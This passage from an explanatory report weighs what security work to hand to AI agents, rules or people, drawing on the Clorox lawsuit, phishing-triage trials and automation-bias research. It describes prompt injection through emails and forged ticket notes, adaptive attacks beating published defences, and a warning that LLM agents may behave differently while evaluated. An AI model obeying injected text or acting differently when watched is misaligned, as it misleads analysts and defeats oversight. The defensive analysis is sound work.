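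Cognizant denies responsibility. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's security. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering expert not involved in the case, told reporters that a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts. Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Hunton, explains that the court treated password resets as a critical security function, not minor administration. The ruling does not establish what happened on the calls, because at that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

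M&S has a reason to describe its attackers as sophisticated, since that reflects better on its defences, while Clorox has a reason to describe its attackers as crude, since that puts more blame on its contractor. If Clorox is right, staff did not follow an existing rule. Neither MGM's filing nor Norman's account of how the attackers got in shows whether staff had no rule to follow, ignored one, or followed one and were still deceived by a well-prepared impostor.

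The remedy depends on which of these happened. When staff skip a check, the organisation can build it into the software, so that nobody can reset a password until the caller has passed. But that would not have made Clorox's fallback questions much safer, because an impostor can often discover a username and a manager's name. An attacker who already has an employee's details, as Norman described, might pass such a test even if the agent is careful.

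Clorox's procedures also required emails to the employee and the employee's manager after each reset, which the company says the agents never sent. An email to the employee may be useless if the impostor can already read that person's mail. The manager's copy is more valuable because it goes to somebody the impostor doesn't control. Clorox says it took three hours to discover the intrusion, so a manager who read the message promptly might have shortened the attack.

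### Evidence that contains instructions

Similar deception works on LLMs, which also separate instructions from data less reliably than conventional software does. A programmer can make database software treat a customer's name purely as data, whatever characters it contains. An LLM, however, receives its operator's instructions and the evidence it has to judge as one sequence of text. Developers mark which part comes from the operator and train the model to give that part priority, but the model doesn't always do so. An attacker can therefore change the model's verdict by placing instructions in the evidence, which security researchers call prompt injection.

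Much of the evidence in a SOC contains text that outsiders can write, such as a suspicious email, a file name or a comment on a ticket, and an analyst's AI agent may have to read it. Anthropic can withhold such text from the classifier that approves its coding agent's actions, but a triage agent has to read the email it is judging.

Even a model that perfectly resisted hidden instructions could still be misled by evidence an attacker had shaped, as described earlier. For example, an intruder might add a false note of approval to a ticket. The note contains no instruction, and a model that weighs evidence sensibly may believe it for the same reasons a person would.

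Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they presented to the 25 security staff they interviewed, but many raised it as a concern anyway. One analyst (A2) said that no reliable defence existed yet. A security engineer (E8) considered the risk high for LLMs open to the public and lower for private ones. That distinction matters little in triage, because a private model still processes emails from strangers. R3, who tests defences by simulating attacks, made a similar point about models that run on a company's own servers, and wanted playbooks for attacks on LLMs.

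Interviews record what practitioners believe but do not measure how often such attacks succeed. The triage benchmarks described earlier do not measure this either. ALERT-BENCH replays a recorded attack, so the attacker could not respond to the agent. AIDA's miss rate of 3.1 per cent does not measure performance against an opponent who writes with the agent in mind.

Tests in which attackers adapt to a defence can produce very different results from tests with fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. Models have improved since, so these rates may not apply to current systems,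 but the gap shows how little a test with fixed attacks can prove. An organisation that buys a triage agent should ask whether the testers could see the agent's defences and retry after failing, and how many attempts they made.

### The same mistake everywhere

When one model decides every case, its errors tend to occur together, whereas human errors vary more. Each arrangement gives an attacker a different advantage.

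Suppose 20 help-desk agents each have a 5 per cent chance of believing a certain story, independently of one another. An attacker who calls them one by one has a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

Now suppose an LLM replaces all 20 agents, and the story has a 5 per cent chance of fooling it. If the model always answers the same story in the same way, repeating the call leaves the attacker's chance at 5 per cent. But a story that works once will work every time, for every account and at every other company that uses the same model with similar instructions.

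On these assumptions, the model is better protection against one attacker with one story. But an attacker can change the story, and may be able to test versions in private until one works, because anyone can buy access to many of the models that companies use. Practising on real help-desk staff is riskier, because a suspicious agent may warn the others. People's mistakes are not fully independent either, since colleagues share training and habits. If Clorox's account is accurate, its help desk made the same mistake on every call.

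The results from ALERT-BENCH suggest that approaches using the same model can miss many of the same attacks. The five earlier approaches all used GPT-4.1 and missed an average of 53.5 per cent of the 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed the same alert at most about ten times (0.535⁵ × 225), but they did so 26 times. The shared model need not be the whole explanation, because some attacks may be hard for any investigator to recognise.

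Correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful. E6, another engineer in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, described a system in which one agent points out another's mistakes. If both agents use the same model and read the same ticket, a false note that misleads one may well mislead the other. The check is stronger if the second agent gets its evidence from another source.

Practitioners in the same study noticed that LLMs tended to flag emails in broken English as phishing. When many organisations use the same model, an attacker who writes fluently avoids that cue at all of them, and a genuine supplier with poor English may have its emails flagged at all of them.

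### Would strict rules be safer?

One defence is to remove the judgement. If a company never resets passwords by telephone, no caller's story will persuade its help desk to do so. Similarly, an intruder cannot influence software that follows fixed rules by writing comments on a ticket if the software ignores those comments.

A strict rule is the right answer for many decisions. Suppose a company has 1,000 genuine reset requests a month, and a strict rule locks out 5 per cent of these callers for long enough to cost $200 each in lost work. The rule costs $120,000 a year. If a breach would cost the $380 million that Clorox claims in its lawsuit, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by just over 0.03 percentage points. Even if a breach would cost a tenth of that, the case for the rule would be strong.

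Strict rules are harder to justify when a refusal can do serious harm. If a hospital made doctors visit an office for every new password, it would sometimes keep one from opening a patient's record in an emergency. Discretion and break-glass access should prevent this kind of wrongful refusal. Strict rules also encourage workarounds such as shared passwords, which can give an attacker another way in.

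Attackers can also exploit rules they know. An intruder can time a theft to fit the backup exception, or enter wrong passwords for administrators' accounts to trigger the automatic lockouts described earlier. Strict rules therefore protect well against persuasion but less well against someone who can arrange to meet their conditions.

### Checking through another channel

A middle course is to let people ask for exceptions but confirm the facts through a channel the requester does not control. For example, a help-desk agent listens to the caller's story, then hangs up and rings the number in the staff directory or asks the caller's manager. The caller can still explain why the case is unusual, but the agent no longer treats the explanation as proof of identity.

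Each check stops some impostors and some honest callers.

| Check | What an impostor needs | Honest callers who may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's name or employee number | Research or a stolen staff list | Very few |
| Code sent to a registered phone | Control of the phone or its number | Anyone who has lost the phone |
| Call back to a number in the directory | Control of that number or the directory | Anyone away from that phone |
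| Confirmation from the manager | The manager's help, or control of the manager's account | Anyone whose manager is asleep or on leave |
| Visit in person with identification | A convincing forgery and the nerve to use it | People who work far away |

The channel must still be independent when the agent uses it. According to Clorox, its help desk changed the phone number on an employee's account at an impostor's request. Any code later sent to that number would have gone to the impostor. A company should therefore protect changes to contact details at least as carefully as password resets, and might wait a day or two before relying on a new number.

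For AI systems, the same principle means treating text in a ticket or email as a claim to check. If a ticket includes an approval number for the transfer from FILES-04, the agent can pass the number to ordinary software, which looks it up in a register that only authorised approvers can edit. The software then compares the server, account and destination with the approved ones and prevents the agent from closing the alert if they differ. An attacker might still mislead the model with a false note, but could not use the note to add an approval to the register.

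Under this arrangement, the model can still use its judgement to work out which approval the writer of an untidy ticket means, or to recognise that none of the usual ones fits. However, the arrangement protects only facts recorded in a trustworthy place. If the intruder can edit the register, or the person who approves transfers is the thief, a fraudulent request will pass the check.

Confirmation also takes time, and sometimes nobody answers, so the decision-maker has to choose what to allow in the meantime. If a help desk can't verify a caller at night, it could issue a temporary login for the one system the caller needs, without access to payroll or permission to change security settings. An honest caller could then keep working until a manager is awake to confirm the request, and an impostor would get much less than a full account.

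## Whether human review catches AI mistakes

Organisations usually guard against AI mistakes by having a person review the AI's decisions. For example, a triage agent proposes closing an alert, and an analyst accepts or rejects the proposal. But reviewers miss some of the AI's mistakes and overturn some of its correct decisions, so review can leave an organisation with more errors than it would have without it.

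### When review adds errors

Let e be the AI's error rate, m the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

em + (1 − e)w.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct decisions.

| AI errors the reviewer catches | AI errors that remain | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
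|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 38% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 5.4% |

A reviewer who catches fewer than 38 per cent of the AI's errors makes the decisions worse. This threshold rises as the AI improves, so if the AI were wrong in only 2.5 per cent of cases, the reviewer would have to catch 78 per cent of its errors to break even. If the AI's error rate were below about 2 per cent, even a reviewer who caught every error would introduce more errors than they removed.

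The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in security they seldom are. A reviewer who stops one theft and escalates ten harmless alerts has increased the number of errors but may have saved the company a lot of money. An organisation therefore needs separate figures for missed attacks and false positives.

Human review also needs enough reviewers. If an AI system proposes 200 decisions a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly, the checks take 33 hours, more than four full shifts. A single analyst working eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes per decision. A Tier 1 analyst needs roughly ten minutes to investigate an alert from scratch, so review saves time only if checking a decision is much quicker than that.

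### Why supervising is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why checking a machine's work may not be quicker or easier than doing the work. Organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than people, then ask people to notice when the machine gets it wrong. The human part of the job becomes harder, and operators lose their skills because they no longer practise them.

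Later researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, as when an analyst misses a theft from FILES-04 because the AI did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an analyst isolates the server on the AI's advice even though the backup schedule explains the transfer.

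People can also trust a machine too little, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Explanations of the AI's answers do not reliably correct either tendency. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much. Explanations helped when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance, but the reviewer then has to do most of the original work.

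In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green used such findings to criticise laws and guidelines that rely on human review. Of the 41 policy documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that none of these approaches had much evidence behind it. An agency can comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone who approves everything. Officials who are free to disagree with an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases, or fail to do so when they should. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

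Green also argued that human review moves blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the system's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A similar dispute could follow a missed attack in a SOC if a manager had given one analyst 200 decisions a day to approve.

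Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the answer to those, whereas an analyst can sometimes settle a doubtful alert by finding a record that the activity was approved. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff corrected many of an algorithm's errors. His critique therefore does not prove that review fails in a SOC, but it strongly supports his proposal that an organisation should have to show that people can supervise a system before it relies on them to do so.

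### Analysts and wrong all-clears

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the best evidence from security work, a randomised trial at Microsoft. Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 analysts saw an AI agent's verdict and explanation for each email. A control group of 52 worked without AI. A third group received the emails in the agent's order, with likely threats first, but did not know an AI was involved.

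The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes. Each queue contained one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict. He gave the second verdict a plausible explanation taken from a similar harmless email. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 20 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 5 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

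The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The last row is the most worrying. Without AI, 17 per cent of analysts (about 9 of 52) mistook the malicious email for a harmless one. When the agent labelled it harmless, 46 per cent (about 26 of 56) did. The samples are small because each analyst saw only one such email, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

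Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The first two rows support him because the differences there are small enough to be chance, although a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect. His conclusion does not extend to the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, where deference is most dangerous because accepting one usually ends the investigation.

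Deferring to the agent led analysts to miss attacks, but it also prevented many false positives. Analysts without AI wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly, while analysts who saw its verdicts wrongly flagged 14 per cent of them.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 emails that the agent calls harmless are malicious. At these rates, reviewers would catch 27 of the 50 but would also flag 133 harmless emails. Missed attacks would fall from 50 to 23, while the total error rate would rise from 5 to 15.6 per cent. Review would be worthwhile if the harm prevented by catching 27 attacks exceeded the harm from 133 false positives plus the work of reading 1,000 emails. Even without counting the reading, a missed attack would have to do about five times as much harm as a false positive.

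Bono recommends a different arrangement, already used in Microsoft's product, in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest. He argues that showing analysts the closed emails has little benefit because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. This is reasonable if the agent hardly ever misses an attack. If it misses one in five, as in the trial, analysts who see only the flagged emails find about 70 per cent of the attacks. The trial's figures imply that also reviewing the emails the agent closed would raise this to about 81 per cent, slightly better than the control group's 79 per cent.

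That extra protection would remove most of the time saved. On the original emails, Bono estimates that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. He attributes 83 per cent of the gain to analysts not having to read the emails the agent had cleared.

The trial has limits. Bono works for the company that sells the agent, although this gave him no reason to exaggerate the agent's effect on missed attacks. He paid participants partly for speed, and they had no colleagues to ask or local systems to search. The invented errors may have been easier or harder to catch than real ones.

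Reviewers in other settings have done much worse. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6 per cent of testers refused the dangerous command. This may be partly because the prompt interrupted a coding task, whereas Microsoft's participants had been hired to judge emails. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its own reviewers will catch mistakes at the rate found in another study.

An AI's tone may also affect whether people catch its mistakes. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested people with no professional experience of the work. Thirty-four judged whether emails were phishing, and 24 with a background in computer science judged whether network traffic showed an intrusion. Each did half the cases alone and half with an LLM they could question. The LLM helped people reject false positives in the email task and find more attacks in the traffic task. But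 participants were more likely to accept an answer that sounded certain, whether or not it was right. Each person saw only six emails or four traffic samples, and one of the models was already old, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

### What SOC staff expect

Thurner and colleagues studied how practitioners see these risks. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine engineers, three people who test defences by simulating attacks, and six managers or chief security officers. All had used LLMs. Participants listed possible uses, rated each for impact and feasibility, and sketched an ideal workflow. The researchers then asked them to argue against their own designs and rate five risks.

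The interviews identified 15 uses for LLMs. Participants thought LLMs were most valuable for writing incident reports and summarising information about new threats, and some already used them for this. Most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. About half attributed unreliable answers to missing context about the organisation. One engineer (E7) blamed "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". In other words, they thought a better model would not help much until the SOC had organised its own information.

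Almost every participant gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because it could let an attack through. One chief security officer (M1) said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Participants thought that inexperience, tiredness, time pressure and fluent explanations would make people check less. M6 said this could happen gradually, with people skipping more and more reviews because the LLM works well, until it is making decisions that nobody meant to give it. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the LLM's output.

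Most participants wanted a person to verify the LLM's answers, and a majority wanted the LLM to lean towards false positives so that people would make the final decision. This would reduce false all-clears, but it would also give reviewers more cases and less time for each. Participants disagreed about who could review the answers. Some thought only experts could reliably spot an LLM's errors, while others saw LLMs as most useful to junior staff.

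Nearly all participants recommended having the model look up the organisation's own documents before answering, which could supply some of the missing context, but only one reported doing this.

The study measures perceptions, not how well LLMs or reviewers perform. Its participants had volunteered to discuss LLMs, and most worked in Western Europe. They may have misjudged why the models failed, since they were experts in security rather than AI. The researchers had included over-reliance in their list of risks, which may have made it more prominent. Even so, Bono's trial suggests the participants were right to worry about missed attacks.

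### Adoption and scrutiny

Many participants wanted an LLM to show its reasoning and sources so they could check them. In the university field study, analysts rarely used the agent until it attached screenshots, which suggests that people are more willing to use AI when they can check its evidence at a glance.

Analysts who use an agent more do not necessarily check its work more closely. Banstola and colleagues found that in 59 of the 108 tickets, the analyst's final report kept at least 95 per cent of the wording in the agent's draft. The analysts could have checked these drafts carefully and found them good, or they could have hardly read them. They changed a third of the agent's verdicts but accepted every verdict of benign, the kind that Microsoft's participants were worst at checking.

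Banstola and colleagues find it reassuring that the analysts were suspicious of the reports until they could verify the lookups. But the researchers note that the agent had no official approval, so analysts used it at their own risk and had good reason to be careful. That caution might fade if managers endorsed the tool. By the last two weeks, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

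### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers learn what an ordinary alert looks like partly by investigating hundreds of them. If AI takes over triage, new analysts will get less of this practice, and a few years later the SOC may have nobody who can tell when the AI is wrong. A4, an interviewee in Thurner and colleagues' study, compared this loss of skill to people forgetting how to read a map and predicted a generation of staff who would rely completely on LLMs.

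This is a reasonable fear, but the study did not measure any loss of skill. Bono's trial is indirect evidence that practice matters. Analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts, controlling for whether they had AI. Bono suggests that junior analysts do better because their daily work includes more triage of reported emails. If so, senior analysts who stop doing triage may also become worse at reviewing it.

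People can also learn from working with AI. Tariq and colleagues found a learning effect when people moved from working with the LLM to working alone. But the email task took only about half an hour, so it doesn't show what happens to people who rely on AI every day for years. M1's company uses an LLM to generate training material for new staff and says they learn the job much faster. E7's SOC has given junior analysts a searchable knowledge base so they interrupt senior colleagues less. This saves time but may also reduce the conversations in which junior staff learn how their colleagues think.

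Restricting the agent to experienced analysts, as the university's SOC did, avoids part of the problem as long as newcomers still have alerts to investigate by hand. A SOC with 200 cases a day could set aside 20 for people to triage without seeing the AI's answer. At ten minutes each, these would take a little over three hours. The SOC could then compare the analysts' verdicts with the AI's and investigate any differences. This would keep people in practice and help measure the AI's error rate.

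### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch AI mistakes by giving them AI recommendations that it knows to be wrong. Dimitrios Bougioukas, an executive at the security training company Hack The Box, recommends such tests in CyberScoop's *Why judgment is emerging as cybersecurity’s defining skill*. His company benefits when employers worry about their staff's skills, but the method is sound, and Microsoft and Anthropic have used versions of it.

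The test errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes. For example, a test could include a planted AI recommendation to close an alert about a transfer from FILES-04. The transfer matches the backup schedule in time and size but goes to an unapproved account, so an analyst who checks only the schedule will accept the recommendation. The organisation should test false alarms and false all-clears separately, because reviewers may be good at catching one and bad at the other. It also has to count how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

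An organisation needs many test errors to get a useful result. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 errors, the measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 72 per cent. Frequent test errors would make reviewers unusually alert, so the organisation might insert only one per 100 cases. At 200 cases a day, collecting 50 results would then take 25 working days. The organisation must also ensure that a missed test error causes no harm, for instance by preventing the software from carrying out a wrong containment action that a reviewer has approved.

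Bougioukas also recommends recording how long reviewers take and whether they change the outcome. A long run of nearly instant approvals suggests that nobody is reading the cases, though an analyst may need only a few seconds if the evidence is simple.

Bougioukas gives an example of a review that works. An AI system recommended disabling an account after an unusual number of logins from an unfamiliar machine at three in the morning. An experienced analyst checked the account's history and found the same pattern every quarter, when the company closed its books. Disabling the account would have interrupted financial settlements and caused days of manual work. Bougioukas does not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the details. But the analyst had a good chance of catching the mistake because they looked for evidence the AI had not considered, instead of rereading its explanation.

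### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the July 2026 amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

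Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much, since the bias persists even in people whom researchers have warned about it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the customer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case.

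*Article 14* has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each reviewer independently accepted half of the wrong matches, only a quarter would get past both. The benefit will be smaller if both reviewers see the same persuasive output.

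The obligations start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. They probably won't apply to most SOC tools. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network, but recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A security product could still be high-risk if it has another use on the list, such as monitoring employees to evaluate their behaviour at work.

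## Deciding what to delegate to rules, to AI and to people

Human review is most useful for cases where the reviewer is likely to do better than the AI. A fairly simple mathematical rule can identify those cases, but it relies on error rates that few organisations can measure well. Most organisations therefore have to decide what to delegate knowing only roughly how often the AI is wrong.

### When to hand over a case

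In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow asked when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to guess. His answer, known as the reject rule, also works for security decisions. Let e be the probability that the AI is wrong about a particular case, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a human review. Letting the AI decide costs eL on average and a review costs c, so the AI should hand over the case when

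e > c / L.

If a review costs 5 and an error costs 50, the AI should hand over any case that it has more than a 10 per cent chance of getting wrong. If an error costs 50,000, the limit falls to 0.01 per cent.

Chow's rule treats a review as a fixed expense and ignores the reviewer's own mistakes. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel included them in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which gave the name "learning to defer" to a method that also models the person. If h is the probability that the person will get this case wrong, the AI should hand it over when

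e − h > c / L.

Suppose an error costs 50 and the AI has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about each of two alerts. The first concerns a student's network tunnel, and an analyst who knows the campus would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The second concerns the night-time transfer from FILES-04. The analyst on duty has the same lookups as the AI and nobody to phone, and would be wrong 18 per cent of the time. Under Chow's rule, the AI would pass both alerts to an analyst. Under learning to defer, it would pass on only the tunnel alert, because reviewing the transfer would cost more than it saved. The company would gain more by giving both the AI and the analyst access to the backup schedule.

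To estimate h, the system has to train on past cases that record both the person's decision and the right answer. Few SOCs have many such cases, because they seldom learn whether analysts were right to close an alert. The estimate can also become wrong once the system is in use. Analysts who made few mistakes with 20 cases a day may make many more when the AI sends them 200.

### A comparison over 1,000 decisions

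Suppose an AI system gets 4 per cent of 1,000 decisions wrong, people get 3 per cent wrong, and each human decision costs 5 in working time. The table compares four arrangements. In the last two, the AI decides 900 cases and passes the other 100 to people.

| Arrangement | Errors | Total cost if an error costs 50 | Total cost if an error costs 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 40 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
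| People decide everything | 30 | 6,500 | 1,505,000 |
| AI hands over 100 cases, including 30 it would get wrong | 13 | 1,150 | 650,500 |
| AI hands over 100 cases at random | 39 | 2,450 | 1,950,500 |

People make ten fewer errors than the AI, but their working time costs 5,000. If an error costs less than 500, the AI is therefore the better choice even though it is less accurate.

Handing the doubtful cases to people costs less than using the AI alone or people alone, at either price of an error. This would still be true if people also found those cases hard and got 15 of the 100 wrong. But the benefit depends on the AI identifying which cases are doubtful. If it hands over cases at random, the total cost is higher than with the AI alone when errors are cheap, and higher than with people alone when errors are expensive.

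The calculation assumes that the organisation knows both error rates, that the AI's confidence scores are calibrated, and that conditions stay the same. Scores are calibrated if, for example, the AI is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Groschupp and colleagues found that one model's confidence was somewhat informative on access requests and another's was not informative at all, so an organisation has to check the scores of each model it uses.

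### Why the error rates are hard to know

Suppose an organisation tests an AI system on n attacks and it catches them all. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which such a lucky result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To claim a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, the organisation would need the model to catch about 3,000 attacks without a miss. In a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is a real attack, collecting that many would take more than eight years, and the organisation would have replaced the model several times by then.

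The triage system REFINE missed no threats in samples of three types of later alerts, but the samples contained only 66, 19 and 5 threats, so its true miss rates could be as high as about 4, 15 and 45 per cent. A company deciding whether to rely on such a system should ask whether it could tolerate miss rates that high.

Even these limits assume that the attacks are independent. An intrusion that raises 200 similar alerts is closer to one test than to 200. Simulated attacks can enlarge the sample, but they only measure how well the AI catches attacks the testers thought of.

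False positives are much easier to measure. The same SOC sees 9,999 harmless alerts a day, so it could learn within a week roughly how many of them the AI would escalate. Most organisations will therefore have good evidence of how much work an AI system saves but poor evidence of how many attacks it misses, and they can easily mistake the saved work for proof that the system is safe.

### An order of work

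Since an organisation often can't prove that the AI's error rate is low, it has to limit the damage an error can cause. The steps below start with the questions that are easiest to answer.

**Identifying the missing context.** The remedy depends on which of the four kinds of context is missing, and it may not involve AI. If nobody has decided which priority comes first, the later steps should wait until someone with authority does, because testing cannot show that the AI chose correctly without that decision. Sometimes the best answer is to remove the task. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries suggest that organisations consider eliminating low-value processes before giving them to an agent. If a detection rule raises the same useless alert every night, repairing the rule is safer than using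 an agent to close the alert.

An organisation should rate each action by its reversibility and its reach, meaning how many people and systems one wrong decision can affect. The rating should reflect how the action works in that organisation, including who would notice a mistake. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but usually nobody has a reason to, so a wrong closure may in practice be permanent.

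**A trial should run the AI beside people without letting it act.** The AI records its decisions, and people decide the same cases without seeing what it decided. Somebody then investigates the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, since the AI and the people may both be wrong when they agree. The trial should last long enough to include rare but regular events. A six-week trial could easily miss the burst of logins when a company closes its quarterly books. Good results don't prove that the AI will behave well later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that LLM agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them.

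**The AI should have limits it cannot change** on which actions it may take, on which systems and how often. Frequency needs a cap because an AI system can repeat one mistake very quickly. If a faulty update makes an agent wrongly detect malware on every computer, a cap of five isolations an hour lets most of the company keep working while somebody investigates. The agencies also advise that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

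**Analysts should recheck a sample of the cases the AI closes.** A random sample gives a fair estimate of how many threats the AI has missed, but a precise estimate takes a lot of analysts' time. Rechecking 3,000 random closures at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, and if analysts find no threats, they have shown only that fewer than about one closure in 1,000 is a threat. They will probably find more mistakes if they concentrate on closures that involve new software or unfamiliar destinations. They should keep the two samples separate, because a sample chosen for its risk is of little use for estimating the overall rate.

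An organisation should withdraw the AI's authority when standards shift, and should write down in advance which changes will trigger this, such as a new model version, a merger or a different storage provider. Standards can become stricter or looser. Chen and colleagues give the example of a known malicious address. Analysts had to escalate alerts about it until the firewall began to block it, after which the same alert was harmless. For this reason, REFINE relearns its guidance from recent alerts instead of adding new lessons to old ones. Suspending the AI also requires enough people to take over its work, so a company that has cut its triage team from twelve analysts to two can't realistically do it, even if its policy allows it.

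The next table applies these steps to three decisions. The limits are illustrative.

| | Access request: a doctor asks for the record of a patient on another ward | Alert type: large transfers at night | Containment: isolating an office laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Whether a colleague asked for help | Whether the transfer has approval | Whether the user is doing something urgent |
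| Reach and reversibility | One patient, but nobody can undo a disclosure | A whole server, and nobody can recall stolen data | One user, whom the help desk can reconnect in minutes |
| Trial | AI assesses the reasons for past overrides, and the privacy office assesses the same ones | AI gives verdicts for three months while analysts decide | AI records which laptops it would have isolated |
| Limits | AI may suggest whom to ask, but only a colleague on the ward can confirm | AI may close an alert only if software finds a matching approval | Five laptops an hour, no servers, and a help desk that answers at night |
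| Checks | Privacy office rechecks a random sample | Analysts recheck random closures and plant some unapproved transfers | Analysts review every isolation |
| Withdraw when | Referral rules change | The provider, schedule or approval register changes | Wrong isolations pass an agreed number |

Each decision needs a different division of work. Ordinary access rules handle routine requests for the record, and people confirm the unusual ones, with break-glass access if nobody answers. The AI does little more here than find the right colleague. For the transfers, the AI finds the approval, a fixed rule checks it, and analysts investigate whatever doesn't match. The AI both decides and acts only in the laptop case, although the evidence about its accuracy may be no better there than in the other two. The company can accept this because a mistake affects one person and is easy to notice.

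### What published guidance recommends

In August 2026 SANS presented the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser in which an organisation records what each of its AI agents may do. Each row covers one workflow, such as removing phishing emails. The matrix divides an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each a separate level of autonomy:

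- Manual: a person does the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI acts, but only after a person approves each action.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards.

An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes without approval but need approval for each deletion. If the company instead quarantines messages so that staff can recover them, it could let the agent handle routine removals on its own. An agent gains autonomy by performing well, and each grant of autonomy expires on a set date. The company also reviews the grant after a significant change to the model, because the agent's record comes from the old model.

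The matrix is useful because it makes an organisation state its choices, but the kind of action is only a rough guide to risk. Isolating a laptop and isolating a factory controller are both "writes". Closing an alert is also a write, and although it is easy to reverse, a wrong closure can do more damage than a deleted email. SANS partly addresses this by asking whether staff can reverse an action before the harm spreads, but the answer has to include the time it takes to notice the mistake. The suggested triggers for withdrawing autonomy have a similar weakness. One is the removal of two legitimate messages in a quarter, which would be an excellent record over 20,000 removals and a poor one over 20. It also counts only the removals that somebody reported. SANS offers no evidence yet that organisations using the matrix make better decisions.

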